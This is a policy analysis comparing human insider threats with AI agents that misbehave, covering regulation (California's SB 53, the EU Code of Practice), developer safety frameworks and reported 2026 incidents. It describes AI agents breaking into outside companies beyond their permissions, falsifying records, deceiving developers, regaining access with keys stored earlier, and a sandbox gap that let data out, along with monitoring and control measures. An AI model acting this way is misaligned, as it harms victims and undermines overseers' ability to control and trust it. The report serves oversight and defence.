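Aftercare is the continuing support and attention that an organisation gives people after it has decided to trust them. US programmes try to reach employees who are on the way to doing harm before they act. Kelly says that things such as relationship and money problems can change an employee's loyalties.

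Aftercare for an agent wouldn't need to cover marital or money problems, but it could cover working conditions that make agents more likely to misbehave, such as being given an impossible task. Agencies could regularly check that an agent's tasks are possible, that its instructions don't contradict each other, and that it has a way to stop and ask for help.

Martin and Mercer also suggest that telling a model "you are a happy employee who loves your job" might help. Agencies shouldn't rely on this, since even direct instructions not to cheat don't always work.

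### Removal

Removing a suspected employee can be slow and awkward. According to Shlegeris and Kelly, the FBI moved its agent Robert Hanssen, who was spying for Moscow, to a post without access to sensitive information before arresting him. An agency can cancel an AI agent's credentials in seconds and doesn't need to find it another post.

But the same model may be running thousands of other agents. Shlegeris compares this to becoming suspicious of all your employees at once, when you can't easily fire everybody. An employer can dismiss one of 100 programmers for repeatedly releasing dangerous code and lose one percent of the team, but if all 100 are copies of one AI model, any fix to the model affects them all.

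An agency that can't work without a model will be tempted to keep it even when there is evidence against it. The War Department says it is building systems that don't tie it to one AI supplier, so that it has more flexibility. Such systems would also make it more realistic to remove a model, provided that staff have practised switching to another.

Unlike a dismissed employee, who remembers secrets, an agent that keeps no notes retains them only if its developer has trained the model on them. Pistillo and colleagues report that a developer has apparently used defence data to train a model further. Some of that information may remain in the model's weights, and cancelling the agent's permissions won't remove it.

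### Broad access and large numbers

Shlegeris thinks AI inside a company is harder to guard against than either staff or outside users. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, he starts with the different ways companies protect themselves against these two groups.

Facebook has too many users to supervise individually, so it relies on automatic limits. For example, whatever a user types into a new post, the software should never show that user a stranger's private messages. Facebook's engineers need wider access to do their jobs, and no fixed set of limits could cover everything they do. Instead, the company has engineers review each other's code and requires more than one person to approve sensitive commands. This works because there are fewer engineers than users, and the company can fire an engineer it catches misusing that access.

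AI agents that do engineers' work may need engineers' access, and they may be as numerous as outside users. Shlegeris concluded that the threat "combines the hard parts of both problems". He found that security staff at AI companies often expected to confine AI agents with fixed limits, as they do outside users. He doubted this would work but wasn't sure.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many agent actions require approval. Suppose half a million people each have agents take 20 actions a day. If checking an action takes 30 seconds, checking all 10 million would take more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. If only one action in a hundred needed approval, about 100 reviewers could do it.

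Several people who replied to Shlegeris argued that agents can have narrow roles. One agent could write code, another could review it, and a third could control access to sensitive data. Companies already divide work among people in this way, even though a programmer with access to everything would get more done. One commenter guessed that an organisation could get at least 80 percent of the benefit of AI with no more than 20 percent of the access. Agents can also work under tighter restrictions than people, because they can request permission for every small step, which would probably make an employee quit.

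These replies are right about what is possible, but actual practice is closer to Shlegeris's prediction. METR found that employees at AI companies often gave agents all their own permissions to save time. Dividing the work also gives less protection if every role runs on the same model. One commenter noted that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a way to cheat their employer, but would find it easier if they shared a brain.

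### The case for calling AI a tool

Other critics reject the comparison with staff altogether. hmartyb, who comments on Shlegeris's post from an IT perspective, calls AI "just the next evolution in automation", like a script. The blog post *Stop Calling Agents Employees* (2026) makes the argument more forcefully. It describes an agent as a text generator wired to tools and credentials, and concludes that this is "an actuator" rather than an employee. An actuator is the part of a machine that moves things, and engineers put guards around it. An employer can discipline employees and hold them responsible, but responsibility for an agent stays with whoever designed the system. Teams that think of the agent as a worker tend to skip the dull work of building guards.

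Some large companies already work this way. In Sacra's *AI Agents Treated as Software*, the security chief of an unnamed Fortune 500 company says that it treats an AI agent "just like any other software purchase", then looks more closely at the agent's permissions, the data it touches and the actions it can take. Mrityunjay Gautam, the security chief of the grocery delivery company Instacart, disagrees. Rasmussen (2026), in *AI agents are the new insider threat*, reports that Gautam wants companies to treat agents as "thinking entities" because they can't secure agents like other software. Okta, which published the article on its website, sells systems for managing who has access to what, so it gains if companies treat agents more like staff.

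The critics are right that an agency may avoid the question of who gave its AI access by telling investigators that the AI "went rogue". But a review at the time of purchase is reliable only if the program keeps behaving roughly as it did then, and an agent may act differently after an update or after reading an unfamiliar document. An agency can therefore call the agent a tool and still need to check it continuously, as it would an insider.

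### Human spies and scheming AI

The memo warns that a misaligned AI model might also try to conceal what it is doing. A scheming AI hides its goals and secretly works against the organisation running it. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* (July 2025), by Shlegeris and his colleague Julian Stastny, compares this danger with that of human spies inside an AI company.

| | Human spy | Scheming AI |
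|---|---|---|
| Shared motives | Few colleagues are likely to be spies, so a reviewer chosen at random is probably honest | Copies of one model may share a goal, so they are poor checks on each other |
| Private time | Can plan at home and meet foreign agents | Runs on the company's systems, where staff can watch it and limit what it learns |
| Physical action | Can tamper with equipment | Would usually have to persuade a person to do it |
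| Abilities | Within a fairly well-known human range | May include some that testers have missed |
| What catching one reveals | Little about any other spies | Possibly a great deal about every copy of the model |

Shlegeris and Stastny consider shared motives the most important difference. Having copies of a model check each other's work doesn't give an organisation the same protection as having employees do it.

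The point about private time depends on someone watching and then acting. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' first message board but did not act on it.

Anthropic reran its models' break-ins with small changes, which an interrogator could not do with a captured spy's decisions. This supports the point about catching a misbehaving model. A government agency might find such reruns harder because it would probably need the developer's help to study the model, and the developer's engineers might not have clearance to see what the model was working on.

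The two authors also gave rough probabilities, each with a question mark: 80 percent for the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology, and 25 percent for the argument that AI models will become deceptive schemers. They thought schemers would be the more serious problem if they appeared. On these numbers, schemers would cause more expected harm than spies only if they did more than 3.2 times as much damage. Redwood Research didn't estimate that ratio.

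These guesses date from mid-2025, before the incidents of 2026, so they aren't current estimates. The incidents aren't clearly a reason to raise the 25 percent figure, because most of them involved agents recklessly pursuing a task they had been given. The figure also leaves out harm that agents do through mistakes or recklessness, so it isn't the overall chance that an AI insider does harm.

### Authorised people who misuse AI

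A spy can also use an AI in an attack without the AI having any goal of its own. An employee could ask the organisation's AI to do work that the organisation would forbid, and it might comply. Government rules on insiders already cover this employee because she is a person, but she can be hard to notice because the recorded activity may be the AI's.

If an employee can open one set of files and an agent she uses can open another, she can reach everything in both sets by asking the agent. People have long obtained extra access from colleagues. Shlegeris recounts that Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, asked co-workers for their passwords. Kelly replies that sharing a password would no longer be enough, because every classified system now requires a second proof of identity. An agent that serves anyone who asks can undo that improvement, and a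 colleague would be more likely to question the request.

SC Media describes an agent at a large technology company that could propose changes to code in nearly a thousand private repositories. Any message on the company's internal chat system could trigger it, and it didn't check the sender. A junior employee with access to one repository, or an intruder who had taken over one chat account, could in effect reach all the repositories.

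The remedy is to limit the agent, on each request, to files that both it and the person asking may open. At the dental practice, the receptionist with a grudge could no longer use the agent to read the manager's files. She could still have it collect every patient's address, because she is allowed to look up addresses one at a time. To guard against that, the practice needs a limit on how many records the agent can export in a day, and a log that shows both the agent and the person who gave it the job.

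## What laws and developers' own rules require against each threat

US agencies' insider rules apply to people, but newer laws for AI developers also treat the AI model as a possible source of harm. The first such US law was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

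SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An organisation that only uses AI, like the dental practice, has no duties under it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk in California

The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

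- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first item describes an AI-enabled attacker. The second depends on whether anyone was supervising the model, regardless of who wanted the harm.

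| What happens | Is it in the definition, if the harm is large enough? |
|---|---|
| A person uses a model's expert help to make a biological weapon | Yes |
| A person has AI agents hack a power company and approves each main step | Doubtful |
| Text planted by an outsider makes an unsupervised agent steal money | Probably |
| An unsupervised agent hacks a company without anyone asking it to | Yes |

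It is unclear whether the law covers a case like the espionage campaign of 2025, because a court would have to decide whether the operator's few minutes of review before an attack were "meaningful" oversight. A court might include such a case, since the law's introductory findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a danger and courts must interpret the law liberally. Read literally, though, the law requires developers to plan for criminals who leave their agents unattended but not for those who supervise them closely.

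### Duties on internal use

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues) warned that nobody appeared to be governing how developers used their most advanced systems internally. SB 53 partly fills this gap. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but "deploy" means making the model available to others. The experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never made available to others.

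A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". That last phrase clearly covers spies and hackers. It is unclear whether a model counts as a party, but the wording on oversight covers a model that gets around its controls.

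The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office accepts these summaries confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and they are exempt from public records requests. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the public heard of it, so a quarterly summary could arrive after such a period had ended.

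The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that does no assessments has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that rules of this kind reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a developer that has promised an assessment in its framework breaks the law by skipping it.

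Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has already broken such a promise. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation holds up, the state's response will show whether it enforces these promises. The case may also lead other developers to promise less, since the law sets no minimum standard for a framework.

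California's SB 53 also leaves a gap around government use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply wherever it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It may therefore do little about the AI agents that US defence agencies are putting on their classified networks.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

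Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Type of incident | What has to result |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
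| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk"; no actual harm needed |

When a developer has to report an incident therefore depends on whether the threat came from the model or from a person. The developer might have to report that a model deceived it even if no one had been hurt, but it would not have to report that a spy stole the weights until someone was injured. Waiting for harm is strange in the case of theft, because a developer can't get stolen weights back, though it can retrain a deceptive model.

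Arnold and Llerena applied these categories to the Hugging Face intrusion soon after OpenAI admitted its role. Because nobody had been hurt, only the deception category could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to make them do so. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest requirement to meet, because the damage had been small. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way, so the result there would probably be the same.

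California's officials agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident they have.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report. The agents' falsified records, which came to light later, make the case for deception somewhat stronger. The case for increased catastrophic risk is also reasonable. The law's definition includes a cyberattack without human supervision, and about 700 agents had just carried one out, though the damage was far below the scale the law requires. The state's answer in August was defensible given what it knew, but it should reconsider. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

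Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that developers must show a model was deceptive and the risk has increased before they have to report anything, even though a main purpose of reporting is to find these things out. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a security failure. This would produce more reports, but each is short, since SB 53 requires developers to give the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

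The law also didn't cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of reported incidents, and the first may include none of the best-known cases of 2026.

### Attempts to widen SB 53

OpenAI had opposed California's earlier attempt at an AI safety law, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask for a stronger SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

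That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion but would leave out the earlier warnings, because in May and June the agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get round internal security. A duty to report such behaviour would have been more useful to outsiders, because a third party may already know about an incident by the time it is involved.

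The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident, though he has an interest in defending it. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

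California also adopted a system of independent AI audits that autumn through two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) advises organisations that rely on AI to follow these laws closely, since outside audits may become a bigger part of compliance. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident does not appear to have changed by early December. In November, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed the reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to improve.

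### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

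Signatories to the Code must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three mostly concern what people could do with a model, and the fourth the model's own conduct. Unlike SB 53, the Code treats help with hacking as a risk whether or not a person supervises the attack.

The Code also settles the question that the US insider rules leave open. Its security appendix requires protection against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes this requirement. A signatory that screens its staff but doesn't protect against threats from its own AI agents would therefore fall short of the Code.

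The rules on internal use are less clear. The AI Act does not specify whether it covers a model that only its developer uses. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory, and signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the EU framework "arguably" covers internal use, but a developer with a dangerous unreleased model might argue that it does not.

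Signatories to the Code have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, whether or not anyone is injured. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this category much better than any of California's, if the Code covers models still being tested.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. The act as passed allows the Commission to fine them, from August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be well over ten times California's penalty for one violation.

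### The developers' own frameworks

Developers had safety frameworks before any law required them, and SB 53 now makes those frameworks enforceable. Most of the frameworks' thresholds concern what a model can do, and a company has to add safeguards when its model crosses one. The companies differ mainly in whether those safeguards are meant to protect against human attackers, the model or both.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 comes closest to setting a single threshold for both threats. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that safeguards be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks". In August 2026, OpenAI's Astra model reached the framework's critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and the company paused some internal work, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity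 incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Pausing internal work reduces the chance that the model will cause harm during development, but it doesn't address misuse by customers.

OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These last two measures are mainly for a model that misbehaves and would do little against a customer with a stolen key.

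Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 has a separate threshold for the model's own conduct, called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which takes account of where a model works as well as how capable it is. In its risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that the security standard it was using did not cover sophisticated human insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service, because this would take more investment than the company had yet made.

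Mythos Preview shows why the two kinds of safeguard need separate decisions. Anthropic gave the model only to selected cybersecurity partners because criminals could have used its skill at finding software flaws. That limited misuse but did nothing about what the model might do inside Anthropic, where staff kept using it. To address that risk, Anthropic had a 24-hour review before internal use that checked, among other things, whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

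The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers misuse and misalignment separately. It describes possible safeguards for internal use of models that might undermine human control, but calls them illustrative, which makes them harder to enforce than firm promises, even under SB 53.

A shared threshold makes sense for hacking, because a model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts unprompted. But thresholds based on ability miss models that do harm with modest skills, such as the Claude models that needed only basic methods to break into real companies during tests. A developer also needs a trigger based on behaviour, such as a new model ignoring its limits more often than the last one.

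### One report for AI misbehaviour and human insiders

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what to include in their summaries of internal risk. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard report that would satisfy all of California, New York and the EU. It covers the means, motive and opportunity both for AI models to misbehave and for employees to misuse or steal models, the same three factors that METR used.

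| | AI misbehaviour | Human insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of the model's abilities, including whether it can act covertly | How much more harm the internal model lets a person do than a public one would |
| Motive | Reward hacking, behaviour in staged temptations, past misconduct | Background checks, security violations, staff flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity | The model's permissions, monitoring, and attempts to defeat the safeguards | Who can use or copy the model, logs, and rules requiring two people's approval |

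A company could publish a summary of the report's section on AI misbehaviour, but would send the section on employees to regulators in a confidential annex, since a spy could use details of vetting and monitoring. The paper acknowledges that a misbehaving model might read a published report too. It argues that developers can control what a model sees more easily than what a person sees, but this is less reassuring for an agent that can search the internet.

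A developer would report on a system only if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. For such a system, the company would send a new report once three months have passed since its last one. If something undermined the previous safety case, such as a serious and unforeseen incident, the company would have 14 days to send an update.

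If OpenAI had treated its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May as a serious incident, an update would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This standard suits human insiders, because an employee who could get the same help with a weapon from a public chatbot gains little from the internal model. It suits AI misbehaviour less well, because a similar public model doesn't reduce the damage an agent can do with access to the company's own servers. Delaney and colleagues do count wider access as an added risk, and it should be the main factor when assessing agents.

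The proposal does not cover mistakes that a model makes because a task is too hard for it. It also leaves out hijacked agents, because the report covers outsiders only when they work with an employee. An outsider who planted instructions in a web page read by a developer's internal agent would fit neither column. The easiest way to cover this case would be to add tests with planted text to the evidence on opportunity.

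The paper also says that reports are only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Organisations that only use AI

In deciding how to run its agent, a dental practice has to rely mostly on voluntary guidance and on general laws that weren't written for agents, because the rules for developers don't cover this.

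NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations test the security of their AI systems, have a way to switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and decide who is responsible for switching it off. These measures apply whether an outsider or the system itself caused the problem. However, the framework predates the widespread use of agents and gives no figures for how much access an agent should have or how quickly someone must be able to stop it.

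In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended protecting against hijacking by using ordinary software to limit what an AI system can do, rather than by trying to filter out every malicious instruction. Such limits, like a payment cap at the bank, also restrict an agent that acts without being told to.

Data protection law is binding, and it applies whether a thief, a hijacked agent or an agent's own mistake caused the leak. If patient records leak, a British practice normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The practice therefore needs records good enough to establish within three days what was lost, even if working out why takes much longer.

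If an agent wrongly pays a bill or locks the staff out of the appointment book for an afternoon, the practice generally has no duty to tell an AI regulator or the agent's supplier. The same fault could then affect hundreds of other practices before anyone notices. The practice can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to accept reports of such faults and warn its other customers.

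## What the two threats share and where they differ

Laws and company rules deal with human misuse of AI and misbehavior by AI systems partly together and partly separately. The incidents give some guidance on when separating the two is worthwhile.

| Case | Whose intent | Where the AI was | Access it used | Who noticed | Time to identify the source | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
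| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A state-sponsored group's | On Anthropic's servers, directed by the group | Stolen passwords, software flaws | Anthropic | About two months to a public accusation | Account bans |
| Theft in Taiwan, 2026 | Unnamed attackers' | Unknown | 85 employee accounts | Dream, from the attackers' own files | No public answer | Unknown |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An outsider's, had anyone used it | In the customer's office software | An employee's right to read files | Aim Security's researchers | No known attack to trace | Microsoft's fix |
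| Hugging Face, 2026 | No person's | In OpenAI's test environment | Exposed login tokens, software flaws | Hugging Face | Nine days after the break-in | Many runs stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Claude test break-ins, 2026 | No person's | In a testing company's exercises | An open internet connection, weak or leaked passwords | Anthropic, from its own records | Up to about seven months | Mostly the end of the test runs |
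| Medicare portal, 2026 | No person's | Inside OpenAI | A flaw in a public website | OpenAI, from its own records | The victim learned after 84 days | Nobody stepped in |

Among these victims, only Hugging Face clearly caught an intrusion itself. When a developer's own agents did the damage, the developer usually found out first and then had to decide when to tell the victim. The delays therefore had different causes. In 2025 Anthropic had to work out who was behind the accounts, whereas OpenAI knew whose agent had entered the Medicare portal as soon as it found the records, but was slow to pass this on.

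### What the attacks had in common

The attacks relied on credentials that someone had failed to protect, whether or not a person directed them. ShinyHunters affiliates usually began with stolen credentials. OpenAI's agents began with tokens that Hugging Face users had left in public, and Claude Mythos 5 entered a security firm's database with a leaked password or key. The damage grew because accounts and programs had access to more than their work required, as Copilot did when it read an outsider's email.

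Both kinds of attack can also move faster than a person could, but neither kind was always faster than the other. A ShinyHunters affiliate took about three hours to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems, and OpenAI's agents took up to 13 hours to gain similar control at Hugging Face. The Claude models, each working alone, spent 10 to 34 hours on a run.

Attackers' persistence may matter more than their speed. An opinion article on the news site CyberScoop concludes that any defence that relies on attackers giving up after a few tries has to change, because the number of tries now depends on their budget.

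In both kinds of attack, the evidence can point to an innocent party. OpenAI's agents worked partly from a poorly protected application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored stolen material in someone else's account at another service. Criminals who use stolen API keys leave their victims' names in the records. A company that struck back at the computer attacking it could easily hit another victim.

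### Deterrence and prosecution

Deterrence depends on fear of getting caught, so it works well on a receptionist with a job to lose and badly on state-sponsored spies, whose government is unlikely to hand them over. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose, but a warning can still change what it does. In reruns, a notice forbidding access made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. However, the notice worked by clarifying what was allowed, and a model that interprets evidence in its own favour may disregard such a notice.

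Courts and regulators can deter the agent's owner instead. OpenAI has offices, revenue and a reputation, so a victim of its agents is probably more likely to be compensated than a victim of foreign spies. Prosecutors might struggle to show that OpenAI knowingly broke into anything, but a civil claim for carelessness doesn't usually require proof of intent.

*Thought for the week*, an October 2026 column by Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, relays advice that companies treat an agent as a privileged user, meaning one with unusually wide powers. As that advice becomes standard, a company that ignores it will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. But the threat of a lawsuit only discourages carelessness, and a careful developer's model may still misbehave.

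### Retraining the source or switching it off

A developer can disable a model that has caused harm, but police cannot disable a criminal's skills. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and of models derived from it. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model.

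A developer can also train its next model differently. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating that the situation was a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

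Switching off a model does not remove what it left behind. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI also missed one version of the experimental model when it shut down the others on 23 July, and stopped it only six days later. An organisation that retires an agent should therefore cancel the agent's keys and search for files and accounts the agent created.

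Restricting a model that criminals misuse achieves less, because they still want what they wanted before and can switch to another model.

### Who holds the evidence

Hugging Face knew in detail what the intruding agents had done but not who had sent them. According to its explanation, quoted by Schneier, it matched its own records with logs the agents had left in an outside sandbox and used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of their disguised commands. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but had not connected it to the break-in. During its investigation, Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which helped establish who had sent the agents when the companies compared findings on 20 July.

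The owner still controlled the evidence after that. Wijk and colleagues had to work on OpenAI's premises to study the transcripts. An owner that cooperates can tell a victim much more than a thief would, as OpenAI did when it listed what its agent had read and written on the Medicare portal. But the owner also has a reason to delay or play down bad news.

Who holds the evidence of an attack depends more on who runs the model than on whether a person intended it. Anthropic held the records of the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies used its service. In Taiwan, outsiders learned how the agents had worked only because Dream found the attackers' archive.

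Most organisations are poorly prepared to establish whether an agent was involved in an incident. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, in which only 26 percent were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose also found that 97.7 percent of the agent visits it judged legitimate carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose sells protection against this problem, but the problem also arose in the Medicare case, where the agency learned whose agent had visited only when OpenAI told it.

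### Does a defender need to know the source?

Some security specialists think it hardly matters whether an attack comes from a person or an AI system. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry for security staff, calls the methods used against Hugging Face mundane. It treats the speed and independence of the operator, "human or model", as the new element. It recommends old remedies such as least privilege, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of programs' accounts.

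Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself. From then on it will look much like a misaligned agent, "except for the very first bit". The technical problems also overlap. An agent may change its behaviour in response to a hidden signal because an attacker planted the signal or because the model learned to do so in training, and a tester has to look for the same sudden change in either case.

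Ngo would instead use the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. He thinks it usually isn't necessary to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

For an organisation under attack, prevention is almost entirely the same for both threats, because fixing a flaw stops both a criminal and a stray agent from using it. Many precautions for an organisation's own agents also work whatever causes an agent to misbehave. The SANS diary describes how ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but let through another kind of network request that could carry data out. An outsider who had hijacked the agent could have used this gap, and so could an agent acting unprompted. OpenAI fixed it in February 2026.

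Safeguards against human misuse can also catch an AI system acting on its own. Anthropic found that the filters that stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its own filters would have flagged the work in the Hugging Face test as unsafe. This is good evidence for Ngo's view, but the companies had switched the filters off because they would also have blocked legitimate parts of the tests. Other measures work against only one threat, such as banning accounts to stop human misuse, or giving an AI agent a way to abandon an impossible task so that it is less of a threat itself.

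Detection is similar for both threats because the victim sees much the same traffic whoever sent the agents. The early probes at Hugging Face were individually too faint to trigger an alert. SANS, the training organisation behind the diary, recommends planting fake passwords and servers as decoys, which agents cannot easily tell from real ones. Even one attempt to use a decoy is a strong warning, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it.

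The company running the agents has to look for different signs than a provider watching for criminals does. The provider can check whether an account holder is genuine and whether a series of harmless-looking requests adds up to an attack. Those checks reveal little when the company's own staff have started an approved test. The company can instead read the agent's reasoning and check whether the agent has contacted anything outside its task.

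The source of a threat matters most when responding to an intrusion, because only the owner of a stray agent can stop it at its origin. A company facing criminals may want to keep its investigation quiet to avoid warning them. But if the intruder is a developer's agent, going public may be the quickest way to reach that developer.

In the first hours of an attack, the victim rarely knows whether it came from a person using AI or from an AI system acting on its own. The victim should therefore contain the damage as if a criminal were responsible, while asking the major AI developers to check their own systems.

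The diary also shows why defenders should keep an open mind about what the source of a threat can do. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it. That was sensible in July, but outside investigators had examined the transcripts by the end of August. The diary also cited as reassuring tests in which the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 percent of hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had by then solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym at least once. Solving a task once in many attempts is an easier standard, but an attacker often needs only one success.

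### Do agents only inherit risk from people?

Other writers think people remain the main danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect people to stay in control of it, and consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that took its instructions too literally or ignored obvious limits would fail early and its makers would redesign it.

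In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) makes the simpler claim that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Cosgrove is chief marketing officer of Mimecast, a security company that sells protection against risky behaviour by employees, so the claim suits the company's business. Mimecast's guide for companies even calls an agent's risk "a direct function of the humans behind them".

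Much of this is true. An agent can do more damage with a manager's account than with a receptionist's, and someone had to install it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Mimecast examined about 80 of its customers in Australia and New Zealand and found roughly 125 AI applications at each. People also account for more of the serious harm on record. One activist using AI took about 140,000 records from one victim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face accessed five customer datasets, and the agent in the Medicare portal apparently reached no personal information.

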